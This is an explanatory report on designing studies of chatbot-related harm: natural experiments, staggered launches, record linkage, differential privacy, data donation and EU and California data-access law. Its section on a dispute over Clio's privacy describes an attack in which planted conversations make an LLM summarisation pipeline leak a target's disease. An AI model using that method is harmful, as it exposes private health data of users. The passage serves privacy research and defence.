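Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. It would first limit them to two hours a day, then gradually lower the limit (Fortune, 2025). In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, a bioethicist warns that losing access might put some children at risk of self-harm. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), some users of companion chatbots supported stronger protection for minors but objected to a complete ban because it also removed a way of coping.

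The age limit suggests comparing 16- and 17-year-olds, who lost access, with 18- and 19-year-olds, who kept it. American emergency departments record suspected suicide attempts by age, so part of the data already exists. But if 5 percent of the younger group had been heavy users with a 30 percent higher risk, ending access would lower the whole group's rate by only about 1.5 percent. A drop that small would be easy to miss among ordinary swings, such as the rise of nearly 8 percent among 12- to 17-year-olds in 2025.

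Some teenagers will also have kept their access. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) notes that it was easy to sign up to Character.AI with a false age, and teenagers who lost access could move to a rival. Researchers would therefore need to know how much use actually fell.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services that would make companies remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and would add special protections for minors. When such rules start on one date across the country, no Chinese region can serve as a comparison group. Researchers could instead compare people just above and below an age limit, or users of services just inside and outside the legal definition. No study of the rules' effects on users appears to exist yet.

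### Checking for parallel trends

All of these comparisons assume parallel trends, and earlier data can show whether that is plausible. In this invented example, one region introduces an age limit at the start of December, and the figures are referrals for anxiety per 10,000 teenagers:

| | September | October | November | December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region with the limit | 50 | 49 | 48 | 46 |
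| Region without it | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Comparing November with December gives an effect of −2, but referrals in the first region were already falling by 1 a month. A researcher can check for this with a *placebo test*, which repeats the calculation as if the limit had begun in November. The result is −1 even though the limit was not yet in place, which shows that the trends were not parallel. If the earlier decline would have continued without the limit, the limit accounts for a fall of only 1.

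Advance notice of a change can distort the "before" figures. Character.AI gave its users almost four weeks' warning, and some may have left or become upset before the limit began. In such cases, researchers should use the period before the announcement as the baseline.

Other changes at about the same time are harder to account for. Researchers could in principle use the August 2025 switch to test whether GPT-4o contributed to psychosis. But OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model again that October, so they could not attribute a fall in cases over the following year to the first switch alone. In Australia, a ban on social media accounts for children under 16 began two weeks after Character.AI's limit, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate there.

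Losing access to a chatbot may also affect people who never used it. A man who loses his Replika companion may spend more evenings with his wife or become less pleasant to be around, and either change would distort a comparison that treated her as unaffected.

### Planning a launch so that researchers can measure it

Companies often release features gradually for technical reasons. If they randomized the order of release and recorded it, they would produce much better evidence than any outage has.

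Suppose a company wants to add long-term memory to a companion chatbot. It could divide a country into 20 regions, randomly choose 10 to get the feature first, and release it in the rest a year later. A gap of a few weeks would be easier for the company but would reveal little about slow harm. Before the launch, independent researchers would publish the outcomes they plan to study, such as thoughts of separating from a partner or new prescriptions for depression, and collect at least a year of earlier data.

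The analysis needs care if more groups join over time. In this example, the feature adds 1 case per 1,000 people for every year since its launch:

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| East (launch at the start of 2027) | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| West (launch at the start of 2028) | 10 | 10 | 11 |

From 2026 to 2027, East's rate rises by 1 and West's stays the same, so comparing them correctly gives an effect of 1. From 2027 to 2028, both rates rise by 1. A researcher who used East as the comparison group for West's launch would find no effect, because the harm in East was still growing. Researchers should compare each new group only with places still waiting for the launch, and some places must wait until the study ends.

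Regional launches also dilute the measured effect, because not everyone in a region uses the feature. If 20 percent of people use it and it raises their risk of considering separation from 10 to 11 percent, the regional rate rises only from 10 to 10.2 percent. As a rule of thumb, detecting that rise would take survey answers from about 360,000 people in each group, and more if the regions differ in other ways. A waiting list would need fewer people. The company could invite people to request the feature, then give it to a random half at once and to the rest a year later. Because everyone in both halves would have wanted the feature, about 14,400 people in each would be enough. But a waiting list would miss effects on whole communities, so the two designs work best together.

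A company can stagger age limits in the same way. If it can verify only a limited number of users' ages each month, drawing lots is a fair way to decide whom to check first. Delaying the protection for some children is hard to justify if the company could protect them all immediately.

The company could also vary how access ends. It might give half of its existing teenage users two weeks' notice and the other half three months' notice, with a gradual reduction and an offer of human support. Comparing distress in the two groups would show how much of the harm of losing a companion depends on how access ends.

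## Privacy limits and legal access to data

A staggered launch could show that more people consider separating in regions that get a new feature first. To learn whether the heaviest users there went on to divorce, fall ill or miss loan payments, researchers would have to link people's conversations to their court, medical and bank records. The linked dataset would be the most informative in this field because it would contain both the exposure and the outcome for each person, but it would also be among the most intrusive ever built. For example, a woman's chat log may reveal that the £400 withdrawal on her bank statement is money she is hiding so that she can leave her husband. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have assembled such a dataset.

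### How record linkage works

*Record linkage* means joining data about the same person from separate sources. It is easy in Denmark, where every resident has a personal number that appears in most official records. Elsewhere, software often has to compare names, birth dates and addresses, then accept pairs that match closely enough. Chatbot accounts are harder to link, because an account may contain only an email address, and a couple may share the account.

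A common design keeps names away from the sensitive content:

1. The chatbot company and the hospital each send a separate linkage office a list of names and birth dates, with nothing about chats or illnesses.
2. The office works out who is on both lists and gives each of those people a random code.
3. The company and the hospital replace the names in their data with the codes and send the result to the researchers.
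4. The researchers can see that one person wrote to a chatbot every night in May and entered hospital in June, but not who it was.

Even the first step reveals medical information, because it shows who is on a psychiatric hospital's list. Matching errors also weaken the results. If one link in ten joins a heavy user to an unexposed stranger's medical record, a true relative risk of 1.3 appears as 1.27.

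### Identifying people without their names

People can still be identified after their names are removed from the data. In a region of 1.4 million people, roughly 730 share any given sex, month and year of birth. At English rates, two or three of them would divorce in a given year. If the data also show that one of those divorced people missed a mortgage payment in March, that person is probably the only match. A colleague who knew about the birthday, the divorce and the missed payment could find the record and read the rest of it.

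Written text can be even more revealing. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names. Reporters soon identified one of them, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, partly from searches about her town and people with her surname. Chat logs are often longer than search histories, and people explain themselves in them. Software can now make such inferences too. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which language models inferred personal attributes from ordinary text with up to 85 percent accuracy, even when the writers had tried to hide them.

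Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) applies three tests of anonymity from draft guidelines by the European Data Protection Board, a body of EU privacy regulators. Data pass if no combination of attributes is unique to one person, nobody can match the data to information about the same person elsewhere, and the data don't support a specific conclusion about an individual. Chats linked to medical records would almost certainly fail all three, so researchers have to control who can see the data and what is published.

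### Secure environments and minimum group sizes

In a *secure research environment*, analysts work on data that they cannot copy or download, and staff check each table before releasing it. An analyst could still recognise a neighbour in the data, but the system can log every search, so anyone who snoops risks being caught.

This helps research because analysts can use exact figures inside the secure environment. In the earlier example of 5,000 exposed couples, they could count 56 divorces where they expected 43, adjust for other causes and export only the relative risk.

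Staff usually apply a minimum group size to published tables. In the Danish study of psychiatric notes, the rule against reporting counts below five removed the exact numbers for seven of the ten categories. If the number of patients with mania rose from one to four the following year, both years' tables would show "fewer than five" and readers could not see the fourfold increase.

Suppression also protects people less well when readers can subtract the published counts from the total. The three published Danish counts add up to 22 of the 38 patients, so the seven hidden categories must contain the other 16. If the researchers had hidden only one category, anyone could have worked out its exact size. Anthropic gives a similar example, in which 70 of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29 show medium, so the remaining one must show high. The usual remedy is to hide a second number as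 well, which withholds more information.

Combining areas can make small counts publishable. If each of Denmark's five regions had three cases of mania, none could publish its own count, but a national table could show 15. An analyst would then know the total but not whether the cases were concentrated in one region.

### Clio and its successor

Minimum group sizes are easy to apply to diagnoses, but conversations do not come in ready-made categories. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to summarise conversations with Claude without anyone reading them:

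1. A model answers questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups similar answers and discards groups with too few conversations or accounts.
3. A model writes a title and a short description for each remaining group.
4. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.

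In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio put 94 percent into the right broad category. A check of its output from 5,000 real conversations found no private information in any of the groups. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a company could afford to repeat the analysis every week.

Several of Clio's privacy protections limit its use for detecting diffuse harm. It discards rare topics and does not support analysis by location, so it could miss a problem confined to one city. In safety investigations, Anthropic turns off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace results to accounts.

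In 2026, Anthropic opened the system, now called Anthropic Insights, to research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that each group used its own questions to study about 250,000 conversations. The researchers received only descriptions and counts.

Because nobody could read the conversations behind a result, badly worded questions were hard to detect. The researchers tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but it contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic. Some questions that worked on WildChat gave misleading results on the real data. Anthropic removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had led the software to answer incorrectly.

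This kind of error could easily lead researchers to report a harm that doesn't exist. If they ask Claude what went wrong in each conversation, it will find something wrong in nearly all of them. Anthropic therefore advises researchers to include a "nothing notable" option or to screen conversations with a separate classifier first.

Each study also used a new random sample, which protects privacy because nobody can build a picture of one user over time. But researchers who compare April's conversations with October's cannot tell whether the same people got worse. Anthropic writes that it would reconsider its privacy analysis if it ever supported studies that follow users over time.

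### A dispute over Clio's privacy

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested whether an outsider could defeat these protections by planting conversations in the data. They attacked their own copy of Clio, using artificial medical chats mixed with real public ones. When the attacker already knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, the attack revealed the target's disease in up to 65 percent of cases, and the answers it extracted were nearly always right. The model that checks for private information missed major leaks.

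Anthropic hired privacy specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify people in the pilot's results. They identified nobody in two weeks, but they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source software project. Anthropic thinks someone could plant conversations, but that this would be far too difficult to be worthwhile, partly because Anthropic reveals the sampling period only after a study. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, might learn the details in advance, and that the Imperial audit did not test this.

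Random sampling supports Anthropic's view. If a study samples 250,000 of 100 million conversations, an attacker would have to plant about 400 conversations for each one that reached the analysis, and the target's own conversation would have only a 1 in 400 chance of being included. The attack also worked on fewer chats when the dataset was larger. But this protection depends on the attack remaining impractical. Automated accounts could make the attack easier, which would weaken this protection but not a mathematical guarantee.

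### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* limits how much a published result can reveal about any one record, whatever else an attacker knows. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, use the standard definition:

Pr[M(x) is in E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) is in E] + δ

Here M is the method that produces the result, including its random noise. The datasets x and x′ are identical except that one contains an extra record, and E is any set of possible results. The formula means that adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is epsilon. The term δ (delta) allows a small exception and can be zero.

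When δ is zero, e^ε is the upper limit on the likelihood ratio, which analysts also use to combine weak signals. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a neighbour's record is in the data. With ε = 0.1, the published result can raise that estimate to at most 52.5 percent. With ε = 1 the limit is 73 percent, and with ε = 5 it is over 99 percent, so the guarantee offers hardly any protection.

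An analyst can add random noise to a count before publishing it, drawn from a *Laplace distribution*, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero. If each person adds at most 1 to the count, the noise needs a standard deviation of √2/ε. At ε = 0.1 that is about 14, whatever the size of the count, so a monthly count of 10 could easily be published as 27 or −3, while a yearly count of 100,000 would hardly change.

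Counts also vary by chance, so what matters is how much the noise adds to that variation:

| True count | Standard deviation from chance alone | From chance and noise together |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 14.5 |
| 372 | 19.3 | 23.9 |
| 100,000 | 316 | 316.5 |

The middle row shows the yearly number of new psychosis cases in the earlier example of a region with 1.4 million people. Noise raises the smallest detectable increase in that number from about 10 percent to about 13 percent, which is tolerable. The effect on monthly figures is much larger. With about 31 cases a month, noise would cause the running alarm, designed to give one false alarm in 25 years, to give one roughly every year.

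The noise added to protect privacy therefore makes rare or local harms the hardest to detect. A small national increase in divorce would still be easy to detect, but a cluster of eight psychosis cases in one town would be hidden. A larger ε would reduce the noise, to a standard deviation of only 1.4 at ε = 1, but would also weaken privacy. How much privacy to give up for an earlier warning is a political and ethical choice.

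Publishing more results also weakens privacy, because the values of ε add up. If a troubled user appears in twelve monthly counts, each with ε = 0.1, the total is 1.2. An attacker who was 50 percent sure that the user was in those counts could then become 77 percent sure. An analyst who wants weekly figures for every age group and region has to add much more noise to each figure or accept weaker protection.

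Liu and colleagues at Google built Urania to give summaries of conversations such a guarantee. The system adds noise to the size of each group and skips groups whose noisy size is too small. A language model chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes the description sees only the most common keywords, so it cannot repeat a private detail from a chat even if it makes a mistake. This makes the descriptions less detailed, and a new kind of harm might have no suitable keyword.

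The differential privacy guarantee applies to each conversation rather than to each user. If ε is 0.1 for one conversation, it can reach 5 for someone with 50 conversations in the data. Heavy users, whom researchers into diffuse harm most want to study, would therefore have the weakest protection.

### Asking people to donate their conversations

None of these summaries show what happened to a user afterwards. Volunteers can fill that gap by letting researchers link their chats to other records. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues propose that clinicians report suspected chatbot-related episodes and invite the patients to donate transcripts. Researchers would ideally link the transcripts to records of hospital admissions, medication changes, self-harm and the use of mental health law. They would collect as little data as possible, keep identifiers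 separate and work in secure environments.

They think transcripts alone are not enough, because two people can write similar things in very different states of mind, and some of the patients at highest risk say the least. They expect the linked data to let researchers estimate rates and effect sizes instead of relying on anecdotes. To do this, researchers would also have to recruit patients not suspected of having had a chatbot-related episode. Otherwise the collection would include only suspected cases, as existing case reports do.

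Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco and Stanford plan to compare the chat logs of patients with mental illness with their treatment records. López González reports the plan in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, and no results appear to be available yet. Karthik Sarma, one of the researchers, distinguishes three possibilities. Heavy chatbot use may be a symptom of illness, much as one of his patients takes a lot of showers when becoming manic. It may set off psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. Or it may bring on an illness sooner, or make it worse, in someone already at risk.

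Dated chat logs could help to distinguish delusions that a chatbot started from delusions that led to heavier chatbot use. If a man's messages doubled in the week after his family first noticed delusions, the chatbot did not start them, though it may have made them worse. If his messages increased before anyone noticed a delusion, that would be weaker evidence that the chatbot was the cause, because early psychosis can disturb sleep and lead to late-night chatting.

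Sarma also hopes to find markers in the logs that companies could use to restrict access or alert parents. These markers could protect some users, but donors would be helping to build a system for monitoring other people. Researchers should explain this when they ask for consent. Donors also cannot consent for the people they write about. A log about a failing marriage contains a great deal about the other spouse, so researchers would need to remove or disguise those details.

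Companies can run their own consent schemes. In its interview studies, Anthropic may combine participants' answers with aggregated summaries of their Claude use. This could connect what people say about their lives with how they use Claude, but it relies on what participants choose to tell the company.

### How refusals can bias the results

The Danish researchers did not ask patients for consent. The region's legal office approved their study under Danish health law, so the researchers could search every patient's notes, including those of people who might have refused. A study that relies on donated data can't include people who refuse.

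Suppose 10,000 people use chatbots heavily and 10,000 use them lightly, and 200 heavy users and 100 light users are hospitalized, so the true relative risk is 2. Half of these people donate their data, except for the hospitalized heavy users, who may be less willing to donate because they are ashamed of what they wrote, or more willing because they blame the chatbot.

| Share of hospitalised heavy users who donate | Hospital rate among heavy-user donors | Hospital rate among light-user donors | Apparent relative risk |
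|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 2.0 |
| 75% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 3.0 |

Refusals can therefore hide the harm completely or make it look much larger than it is. A bigger study would not fix this, since the same kinds of people would still refuse. If the law allows it, researchers could compare the total number of hospital admissions among donors and non-donors, then give more weight to the kinds of people who are underrepresented among donors.

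Kwesi and colleagues surveyed 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional or social support at least monthly. Of nine privacy and security controls, those that let people delete what they had written did most to increase their willingness to confide, though many doubted that deletion would work. If people use these controls, even a willing donor's log may lack the most sensitive conversations, so researchers should ask donors whether they have deleted anything.

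### Access under European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation treats health information as a special category. Organisations need a specific legal ground to use it, such as explicit consent or research with safeguards set out in law. A chat in which someone discusses their depression probably counts as health information.

The European Health Data Space regulation, in force since March 2025, should make medical records easier to study. It sets up national bodies that will give researchers permits to analyse health data in secure environments, and lets patients opt out. Most of these rules are due to apply from March 2029. The regulation's list of data types includes medical records and data from wellness apps but does not name conversations with general chatbots.

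Researchers may be able to get data on conversational AI through the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online platforms and search engines. The DSA places extra duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced that it had designated ChatGPT a very large search engine under the law (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). By January 2027, OpenAI must start to assess and reduce risks that include harm to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being.

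It is unclear how far this covers ordinary chats. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, and that many conversations involve no web search. The Commission does not appear to have separated search from chat. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI may have to assess the chat function anyway, because the law also covers "related systems". Their reading is reasonable, but neither the Commission nor a court has settled the question.

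Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) describes two ways for researchers to get data. They can ask a company directly for data that is already public, which is of little use here because most chats are private. For other data, a national regulator must approve the researcher and then send the company a formal request. The European Commission expected regulators to approve the first researchers from October 2025. Van Bael & Bellis' *Delegated Act on Data Access under the DSA* (2025) summarises the detailed rules, under which the regulator can require researchers to use a secure environment and must take personal data and trade secrets into account.

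Companies can object to a request, and Tech Policy Press warns that neither the researcher nor the regulator has much opportunity to check whether an objection is justified. The Weizenbaum Institute reports that researchers using the simpler route to public data also faced stalled requests, inconsistent forms and poor data in the route's first year. Enforcement can work, but it is slow. EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted the social network X's plan for researcher access in July 2026, more than two years after opening its case.

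A request for millions of identifiable chats would probably fail on privacy grounds. Researchers might do better to ask OpenAI for monthly counts of each distress label, the number of users behind those counts, the classifier's error rates and the date of every model change. They could then correct the counts for false flags and model changes, which outsiders cannot do with the rates OpenAI has published.

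The 45-million-user threshold is a poor guide to risk. A companion app with 5 million European users who are very attached to it would have none of these extra duties, although those users might be at far greater risk than most ChatGPT users.

### Reporting duties in California and other states

American states have concentrated on what chatbots must do in a crisis. Kwesi and colleagues note that California requires suicide-prevention measures, New York requires companion chatbots to show certain notices, and Illinois and Nevada ban AI from providing mental health treatment. They argue that these laws mostly leave out general-purpose chatbots that people use for support. Many users believe, usually wrongly, that American medical privacy law protects what they tell a chatbot.

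California's SB 243 is the most relevant law because it also creates a public statistic. As enacted in October 2025, it requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year, from July 2027, how many times they referred users to a crisis service and how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The reports must not contain personal information, and the state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish the data. The law defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to meet a user's social needs, so it may cover some general chatbots too.

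The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 conversations a year that should lead to a referral. If its software detects half of them, the company reports 50,000. If better software detects 80 percent the next year, the company reports 80,000. A headline could then describe a 60 percent rise in suicidal users when the only change was that more of them got help. A company that wanted a low number could also make its software less sensitive.

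The law does not require companies to report how many people use the chatbot, how many different people received referrals, or how often the software makes mistakes. With these three figures, analysts could turn the referral count into a rate and follow it over time, without revealing anything about an individual.

### Deterrence and company control

One objection to collecting this data is that people may stop confiding in chatbots if they think someone is watching. Some would turn to a friend or a doctor instead, but others would tell nobody. This would also distort the statistics, and a company could mistake fewer disclosures for less harm.

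The survey by Kwesi and colleagues makes this risk plausible, though it asked people about hypothetical chatbots rather than observing their behaviour. It also suggests that a protection can fail because it is inconvenient. Participants recognised that extra login checks would make their accounts safer, but they were less willing to use a chatbot that required them, partly because the checks would be a nuisance at a vulnerable moment.

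Reporting only aggregate results reduces the intrusion, but users still have to trust that the company does nothing else with their chats. This is harder when the company uses similar software for anonymous research and for investigating individual accounts. Companies could build trust by explaining the two uses separately in plain words and by letting outsiders check that they follow the rules.

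Conversely, companies could use privacy as an excuse to hide harm. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition gives companies a reason not to publish usage data even when publishing it would serve the public. In the 2026 pilot, Anthropic chose partners it already knew, reviewed every group description before sharing it and had the final decision on what to release. It altered or removed between 1.8 and 3.3 percent of the descriptions in each study, not counting the Oxford question, which it dropped entirely.

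Anthropic also accepted some limits on its control. The agreements allowed the researchers to publish inconvenient findings, and the company told them why it had removed each item. Under its privacy rules, an unflattering result about users in general does not count as a privacy harm. These safeguards are useful, but they depend on Anthropic, which can end the programme at any time.

Independent audits are the best answer to both objections, because auditors can examine raw data that should never be public. The audit at Imperial College tested whether the published results exposed anyone, so a different audit would have to test whether the results were true. Auditors could, for example, label a random sample of conversations by hand in a secure environment and publish only the error rates. The DSA already requires yearly outside audits of how designated services meet their duties. *5 Things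 to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes the resulting documents as lengthy, legalistic and often hard to understand, so regulators would need to ask explicitly for numbers that analysts can compare from year to year.
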